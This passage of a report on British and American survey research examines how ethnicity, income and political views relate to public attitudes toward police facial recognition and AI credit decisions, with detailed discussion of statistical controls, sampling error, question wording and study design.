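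The difference between richer and poorer people was largest for welfare assessments, the use that people on low incomes are most likely to face. But it was almost as large for driverless cars and cancer diagnosis. This pattern fits a general wariness of AI better than a fear of being judged.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that income seemed to be driving attitudes, because it remained significant when other characteristics were held constant. But significance depends on sample size as well as the size of the difference. The survey included 1,319 people on low incomes and only 198 Black respondents, so it could measure the difference for income about three times as precisely as the difference for Black respondents. In Sippy and colleagues' model of attitudes to facial recognition, the estimated difference for Black respondents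 was 50% larger than the difference for income, although it only just reached significance.

Sippy and colleagues' model for facial recognition used only 2,839 of the 3,513 respondents, and their model for loans used 2,554, presumably because the others had not answered every relevant question. If Black respondents were excluded at the same rate as everyone else, about 160 remained for facial recognition and 145 for loans.

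With a standard error of 0.16, a coefficient is statistically significant only if it is more than about 0.31 from zero. If the Institute's model was about as precise, its coefficient for Black respondents could have been −0.30, which is not significant but is close to the −0.36 in the other model. The results of the two analyses may therefore be much closer than their conclusions suggest. If the true difference for Black respondents were −0.39, the same as the estimate for Asian respondents, a survey this size would find no significant difference about a third of the time.

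Another reason for caution is that both models use net benefit scores rather than concern alone, and a group can be less concerned but still have a lower score. People on low incomes were less concerned than the public about large language models, yet they had lower net benefit scores than people on higher incomes because they also saw less benefit. Similarly, Black respondents could be much more concerned than others about facial recognition but have only a slightly lower net benefit score if they valued its benefits more.

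The regressions therefore do not show how much of the 18-point gap in concern would remain among people of similar age, income and education. The Institute has published the survey data and its analysis scripts, so other researchers could fit the same models with concern as the outcome.

### Political views

In Britain, people with different political views disagree most about AI that the state uses to judge or watch people. Sippy and colleagues compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third.

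| Average net benefit score | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Welfare assessments | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Loan assessments | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Cancer diagnosis | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Left-wing and right-wing people hardly differed over cancer scans or driverless cars, so the left is not more hostile to every use of AI. The gap was wider for automated loan assessments, though not the widest. On average, people on the left were slightly more worried than positive about these assessments, and people on the right were the opposite.

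Political groups also differ widely over specific risks of facial recognition. Among the left-wing third, 63% worried that it could lead to false accusations and 24% that it would be more likely than the police to discriminate, compared with 45% and 9% of the right-wing third. Libertarians and authoritarians differed by almost as much on false accusations (61% against 47%) and slightly more on discrimination (25% against 9%).

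Left–right views could explain very little of the gap between Black respondents and the public in worry about false accusations, even though the difference between left and right was larger (18 points, compared with eight in the detailed findings). If every Black respondent had belonged to the left-wing third and answered as that third did, 63% would have been worried, compared with the actual figure of 62%. Political views could therefore account for the whole gap only if nearly all Black respondents were in that third.

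NatCen's *Political attitudes shape public perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025), the press release for this research, describes attitudes to AI as strongly influenced by political values, but the research itself describes the links with right-wing views as relatively weak. Political values, ethnicity, income, age, education and digital skills together accounted for about 16% of the variation in net benefit scores for facial recognition and only 5% for loans, so most of the variation was among people who are similar on all these measures.

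The ethnic gap in British scores for facial recognition remained after controlling for political values. In *Who Trusts the Algorithm?*, the gap was no longer statistically significant after similar controls, but the study was small enough to miss a moderate difference.

### Which characteristics to control for

Adding a characteristic to a model may or may not make the comparison fairer, depending on whether that characteristic is a confounder or a mediator.

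Suppose researchers want to know whether being scanned by live cameras makes people more worried. People who live in city centres pass more cameras, but they may also be warier of the police for unrelated reasons, which would make living in a city centre a confounder. If the researchers ignored it, they might wrongly attribute an existing difference to the cameras, so they should compare people who live in similar places.

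Trust in the police is more likely to be a mediator. If bad treatment by officers lowers trust, and lower trust makes people fear facial recognition, comparing only people with equal trust would remove that part of the gap. This comparison would show whether anything besides trust was involved, but readers could easily mistake the result for evidence that Black people were no more worried than others.

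Income differences between groups may or may not result from discrimination. In the invented example, the six-point gap in worry disappears among people with equal incomes. If group B is poorer because its members are mostly young and early in their careers, the gap is little evidence of how anyone has treated them. If group B is poorer because employers have discriminated against its members, the extra worry is partly a result of that discrimination, although neither the police nor a lender caused it. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a regression cannot show which explanation is correct.

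Political values are even harder to classify. The British libertarian–authoritarian scale includes a statement that people who break the law should get stiffer sentences. People whom the police have treated badly may disagree partly for that reason, so controlling for the scale could remove some of the effect of bad treatment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's model has a similar problem because it controls for whether people think technology makes society better or worse. People may answer pessimistically partly because they fear police cameras, in which case the model controls for a consequence of the worry it is meant to explain.

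The results for graduates depend on which model is used. In the Institute's model, graduates had significantly lower net benefit scores than other people for most uses of AI. In Sippy and colleagues' model, which included political values, they scored significantly lower only for facial recognition, and by just 0.11 points. The most likely reason is that graduates tend to be more libertarian, so political values account for much of their scepticism in the second model. Both results can be correct, because graduates are more sceptical than other people overall but not much more sceptical than non-graduates who share their politics.

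The main analyses of ethnicity therefore answer different questions.

| Analysis | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Share of each ethnic group concerned, with no adjustment | Are worried people more common in some communities than in others? |
| Ada Lovelace Institute regression | Do ethnic groups differ in net benefit score among people with similar incomes, education, awareness and views of technology? |
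| Sippy and colleagues | Do they differ among people with similar political values, incomes, ages, education and digital skills? |
| Consumer Reports | Do they differ among Americans with similar party, income, age, education, region and use of AI chatbots? |

The first question is the most useful one for a police force deciding whom to consult, because people who live near a camera van are just as worried even if their income or politics helps to explain why. The other questions matter more to someone studying the causes of that worry.

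### Party and race in American finance

The choice of controls matters most in the American evidence on AI in finance. Strong concern about bias varies by party, and Black and White Americans differ in which party they support, so we would expect a racial gap in concern even if Black and White supporters of the same party were equally concerned.

The table combines the Consumer Reports figures for each party (in brackets) with invented but roughly realistic figures for party support. The gap would be about six points.

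| | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat (39% very concerned) | 75% | 40% |
| Neither (30% very concerned) | 15% | 15% |
| Republican (23% very concerned) | 10% | 45% |
| Very concerned overall | 36% | 30% |

Consumer Reports controlled for party, so its report would not have shown a gap like this one, even though more Black than White Americans would have been very concerned.

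Such a gap would also be hard to dismiss as political. Many Black Americans support the Democrats partly because of the party's record on civil rights, so their politics and their concern about biased lenders may both come from experience of discrimination. If so, controlling for party would remove some of the concern that the survey was meant to measure.

Researchers could avoid much of this ambiguity by publishing the ethnic gap first without adjustment, then adjusted for age and place, then for income and education, and finally for politics and trust. Readers could then see where the gap shrank and judge whether each step removed a confounder or part of the explanation. The Home Office could do this for police facial recognition, because its survey recorded age, region, education and trust in the police as well as ethnicity.

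## Small samples, question wording and other measurement problems

British surveys include few Black respondents, which limits the reliability of even adjusted figures. The best-known gap, an 18-point difference between Black respondents and the public in concern about police facial recognition, is based on a sample of 198 Black respondents. That gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, but many of the smaller ones could be. Changing a question's wording can also shift answers by as much as the largest ethnic differences in these surveys.

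### The margin of error on the best-known gap

The 95% margin of error for a percentage is:

margin = 1.96 × √(d × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of people who gave the answer and n is the number of respondents. The design effect, d, is the factor by which weighting and sampling inflate the variance compared with a simple random sample of the same size. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of about three percentage points for 1,000 respondents under perfect sampling.

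For Black respondents in the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, p is 0.57 and n is 198:

- with d = 1 (a simple random sample), the margin is 6.9 points
- with d = 1.45 (the design effect in the Home Office survey), it is 8.3 points

The second figure is probably closer, but it may be a little high because part of the Home Office's design effect comes from weighting down groups that the researchers deliberately oversampled. That weighting adds no error within those groups.

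The figure for the public has a margin of less than two points, so the margin for the gap is also about eight. The true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 26 points. A gap of five or six points in the same survey could easily be due to chance. The survey gives two conflicting figures for worry about false accusations. If 62% of Black respondents were worried, the eight-point gap with the public is borderline significant. If 66% were, the gap is 12 points and clearly significant.

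Because the public includes the minority itself, the gap also needs a small correction. If Black people are a share w of the population, then:

gap with the public = (1 − w) × gap with everyone else

With w at about 4%, the 18-point gap becomes about 19 points. The correction would matter more for a larger group.

More respondents would help, but detecting a small gap takes many more of them than detecting a large one. When about half of people are concerned, a survey with this design effect needs roughly 280 Black respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of ten points, and about 1,140 for a gap of five points.

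### Who joins the panels, and who cannot

The Ada Lovelace Institute invited 353 Black panel members, and 56% took part, slightly below the rate for the whole sample. At that rate, the panel would have needed about 680 Black members to meet the target of 380 respondents.

The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged in *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), a review of existing research, that its first survey had too few Black and Asian respondents to represent their views well. That survey covered 17 uses of AI but asked each respondent about only some of them, so even fewer Black and Asian respondents answered each question. The Institute tried to fix this in its second survey, which covered eight uses and asked everyone every question. More people answered each question as a result, but there was less room to ask about their experience of particular systems.

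Other researchers have reached far more Black respondents. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of how Americans perceive AI, had 12,903 participants, of whom 1,838 were Black. But the participants' average age was 38, and 44% had a bachelor's degree, so they were on average younger and better educated than American adults. Weighting can correct for this only if the older people and non-graduates who took part hold similar views to those who did not.

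Quotas have a similar weakness. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) points out that they guarantee a minimum number from each group but not the right combinations of characteristics. A sample could contain the correct shares of Black people and pensioners but almost no Black pensioners.

Response rates also leave out some refusals. The Home Office's 40% and the Ada Lovelace Institute's 62% are shares of people who had already agreed to join a panel. Suppose half of Black adults would never join one, and concern about police technology is ten percentage points higher among them than among those who would. A survey would then understate concern among Black adults by five points, even if every panel member answered. Nobody knows whether the difference is that large, but people who distrust institutions have an obvious reason not to sign up.

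Some surveys exclude people who lack internet access or aren't fluent in the languages offered. The Home Office survey was online only, unlike the Ada Lovelace Institute's. Consumer Reports offered its survey in English and Spanish, so its figures for Asian Americans leave out people who speak neither well. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) acknowledges that its international survey about AI excluded people who were not fluent in English, the only language available.

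Panels that recruit through home addresses also miss people in prison. Prisoners are about 0.2% of adults in Britain, so including them would hardly change a national percentage. But nearly all of them have a custody photograph, and many have a risk score, so the surveys leave out some of the people with the most direct experience of these systems.

Broad ethnic categories can also hide differences among the people who do take part. If half of Asian respondents belonged to communities where 65% were concerned and half to communities where 39% were, the published figure would be 52%, which describes neither group. About 12% of Asian people in England and Wales are Bangladeshi, so a sample of 433 Asian respondents would include only about 50 Bangladeshi people, and results for them would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

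Surveys of the same small community can also produce very different estimates. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites British health research in which one agency put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%. The agencies' figures for the white majority showed no such discrepancy.

### Ethnicity as a stand-in for exposure

A larger sample would measure the ethnic gap more precisely, but ethnicity would still be a poor measure of who has dealt with a system. If exposure is the only reason two groups differ, then:

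gap in concern = effect of exposure × difference in exposure between the groups

Suppose being scanned by police makes someone 30 percentage points more likely to be concerned, and that police have scanned 30% of Black people and 10% of White people. The gap in concern between the two groups would be six points (30 × 0.20). Using that gap to estimate the effect of being scanned would understate the effect by a factor of five.

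An ethnic gap in concern can also overstate the effect of exposure. If Black respondents worry more because of how officers treated their relatives, the gap could be large even though being scanned has no effect. The size of the gap alone is therefore weak evidence for or against an effect of exposure.

Asking people whether police have scanned them is only a partial solution, because many do not know. In the following invented example, 50% of people whom police have scanned are concerned, compared with 30% of everyone else.

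| Respondent's answer | Share whom police have really scanned | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, police have scanned me" | 60% | 42% |
| "No, they have not" | 10% | 32% |

The true difference is 20 points, but the survey shows only 10 because each row mixes the two kinds of people. Random mistakes like these shrink the estimate. Mistakes that depend on a person's attitudes may inflate it. If worried people are quicker to assume that a camera scanned them, scanning will appear to cause concern even if the concern came first. The same applies to people who suspect that an algorithm refused them a loan.

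### How wording moves the answers

The questions themselves can make more difference than who answers them. In each row below, the same survey produced both figures.

| Survey | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office | 50% accept officers using a phone app to identify someone | 73% accept it if the person presents a risk of harm |
| Home Office | 19% worry that facial recognition is unreliable or inaccurate | 49% worry about false identification of suspects |
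| YouGov | 10% trust AI to make financial decisions automatically | 56% trust AI to flag unusual transactions |

The first row shows the effect of giving a reason for the search. Even the least popular reason, someone refusing to give their details, was acceptable to 57%, a larger share than accepted the search when it was described in general terms. In the second row, both answers are about the software making mistakes, but the more popular one mentions a person who would suffer. The American figures from YouGov also reflect a real difference between the tasks, since an unnecessary fraud alert matters less than a bad investment.

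Naming a target group in the question affects ethnic gaps in particular. Pew Research Center found a 30-point difference between Black and White Americans when it asked about surveillance of Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. If a question asked about harm to "people" in general, respondents would have to decide which people it meant, and the gap might well be smaller.

Descriptions can also leave out what people fear. In the phone app scenario in *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, the officer had "reasonable grounds" to approach the person. In the live camera scenario, an officer reviewed the match before approaching. Respondents who expect officers to stop people without good grounds had to set that expectation aside to answer. If Black respondents are more likely to have this worry, the wording probably made the ethnic gap smaller than it would have been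 if respondents had judged the technology as they expect police to use it.

It also matters whether a question mentions a human, as the British one on loans did. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on loans or parole without human supervision. The survey asked the same question about both, which a comparison of credit and criminal justice needs, but when over 90% of people give the same answer, there is little room for groups to differ.

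### Tick-lists, "unsure" and strong answers

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Home Office both measured specific worries by asking people to tick all that applied from a list. *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) tested this format on 4,581 Americans. A random half got tick-lists of bad experiences, such as losing a job, and the other half answered yes or no to each item. The yes/no format produced figures eight percentage points higher on average. Since people rarely invent such experiences, the higher figures were probably more accurate.

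Attitudes may be more sensitive to the question format. In an earlier experiment, 78% said that "honor and duty are my core values" described them well when they had to answer yes or no, but only 44% ticked it on a list. People also favoured whichever trait came first on the list, with 57% ticking the first and 42% the last.

The evidence is not entirely consistent. Lewis and Sauro (2023), in *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, found no difference between the two formats when both appeared in grids. One objection to yes/no questions is that some people agree with anything, but Smyth et al. (2006) found that this was not a substantial problem in web surveys.

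Tick-lists could make ethnic gaps look smaller, because if everyone leaves out the same proportion of their worries, the gap shrinks by that proportion. If people under-ticked as much as in the honor and duty example, a 20-point gap would shrink to about 11. This may partly explain why Black respondents differed from the public by 18 points on overall concern, which they rated on a scale, but by less on the specific worries they ticked. Another possible explanation is that the groups agree about the dangers but differ in how seriously they take them. Lau and Kennedy also found that the format hardly changed the order of the items, so the lists are a better guide to which worries are most common than to how common they are.

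Results also depend on how "don't know" answers are counted. When Consumer Reports asked whether AI in finance would increase or reduce bias, 39% of Americans were unsure. Excluding them raises the share expecting more bias from 26% to 43%. How many people say they are unsure depends on the other answers available. 39% were unsure whether the benefits of financial AI outweighed the risks, but when asked how they felt about its growing use, 26% chose "neutral" and only 15% said they did not know enough.

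Dreksler and colleagues report that only 11% of the questions in a large database of AI surveys offered a "don't know" option. Without one, people who have no opinion may pick an answer at random, which can make differences between groups look smaller. If 40% of each ethnic group did this on a question with two answers, a 20-point gap among people with real views would appear as a 12-point gap.

Groups may also use the same scale differently, so one person's "very concerned" may be another's "fairly concerned". Several of the largest gaps are in the share of people who chose the strongest answer, including Pew's figures for people who thought police would "definitely" monitor minority neighbourhoods more and the ICO's for people who agreed "strongly" that accuracy was unequal. The 18-point gap is less affected because it combines "fairly" and "very". A habit of giving high ratings would raise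 someone's scores for both benefit and concern, so it cannot easily explain why Asian respondents had a lower net benefit score for facial recognition.

Researchers can test whether groups use an answer scale differently by describing an invented person, perhaps someone who avoids streets with cameras and has complained to the police, and asking everyone how concerned that person is. If one group says "fairly concerned" and another says "very concerned", the groups probably mean different things by those words.

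### Many comparisons, and the interests behind them

The Ada Lovelace Institute focused on four groups (Black, Asian, low-income and digitally excluded people) and eight uses of AI, so comparing each group's concern with the public's takes 32 comparisons, before any other questions are considered. Even if no group differed from the public, 32 independent comparisons would have about an 80% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level.

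A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 32 comparisons, a gap must be about 3.2 times its standard error to pass. The 18-point gap passes, at more than four times. Sippy and colleagues' results after adjusting for other characteristics are more mixed. They estimated 16 ethnic differences, so each must be about three times its standard error. The difference for Asian respondents on facial recognition passes, but the one for Black respondents, at 2.25 times, does not. This correction is too strict if researchers had singled out facial recognition in advance, as they had good reason to do.

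Reporting only statistically significant gaps also makes them look larger than they are. Suppose the true gap on some question is six points, and in a survey the size of the Ada Lovelace Institute's, a measured gap must exceed about eight points to be significant. About 30% of such surveys would find a significant gap, and the average gap they reported would be 11 points.

Those who commission surveys usually have an interest in the result. The Home Office wants police to use more facial recognition, and its researchers designed the questionnaire with a contractor after consulting police bodies and an ethics group. In the summary of its report, acceptance is 97% for retrospective searches and 84% for the phone app, but these figures include people who found a use only "sometimes" acceptable. Counting only those who said "always" or "usually" gives 81% and 50%. The report accurately gives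 both sets of figures, but someone who read only the summary would think the phone app much more popular than it is.

Campaigning organisations make similar choices. Consumer Reports, which supports a legal right to correct personal data used in AI decisions, publicised a finding that 91% of Americans would want to correct wrong information behind a hiring decision. Few people would probably say no to that question. Companies can also choose whom to survey, as Kikoff did when it asked people trying to build credit about the kind of tools it sells.

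The answers may still be true. The best protection is to publish the full data, as the Ada Lovelace Institute has, because others can then look for results the sponsor left out. Consumer Reports publishes the wording and overall results of every question in its 2025 survey, but the Home Office has so far published only headline findings.

### A study that could settle the question

The best way to find out whether exposure makes affected communities see more risk would be to interview the same Black and White residents before and after live cameras arrive, in areas with and without them. The results might look like this invented example:

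| Concerned about police facial recognition | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black residents, new cameras | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Black residents, no cameras | 50% | 53% | +3 |
| White residents, new cameras | 35% | 38% | +3 |
| White residents, no cameras | 35% | 37% | +2 |

The cameras raised concern by seven points among Black residents (10 − 3) and by one point among White residents (3 − 2), so they widened the gap between the two groups by six points. They cannot have caused the 15-point gap that already existed.

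Police often choose where to send cameras based on crime, so areas with and without them may differ in other ways. The Home Office could solve this by drawing lots to decide which of several equally suitable areas gets a new camera van first.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point widening of the gap, the study would need about 900 people in each of the four rows at the final interview, assuming people's answers were fairly stable over time. If there were three interviews and a fifth of participants dropped out after each of the first two, researchers would have to recruit about 5,600 people, half of them Black. Detecting a six-point widening like the one in the example would take nearly three times as many.

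Researchers should measure exposure from records where possible. With participants' consent, police could supply records of stops, arrests and facial recognition alerts, and lenders could say whether software had decided an application and what the result was. Police delete the facial data of passers-by who do not match a watchlist, so researchers would have to use the times and places of deployments and participants' usual journeys to estimate who had walked past a camera.

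For credit, researchers could follow customers of a bank that is replacing its loan officers with a model, and compare them with customers of a bank that is keeping its loan officers. Participants in both the policing and credit parts of the study should answer the same questions about both areas: how concerned they are, how likely they think unfair treatment is, and whether they support the system. A random half should also read who would otherwise make the decision, such as an officer choosing whom to stop or a loan officer judging an application. This would show whether reading about the human alternative changes the gap between ethnic groups' answers in each area.

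The survey should ask yes/no questions instead of using tick-lists, offer a "don't know" option and be available in several languages. People from the affected communities should help to write the questions. This is still rare. Of the 44 papers on AI surveys that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, 38 had no feedback from participants at the design stage. Before the first interview, the researchers should publish the few comparisons they plan to make, and afterwards report all of them.

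A cheaper start would be to add a few of these questions to Understanding Society, a British study that interviews the same households every year and has recruited thousands of extra people from ethnic minorities. Researchers could then match the answers to the dates when police began using live cameras in each area.
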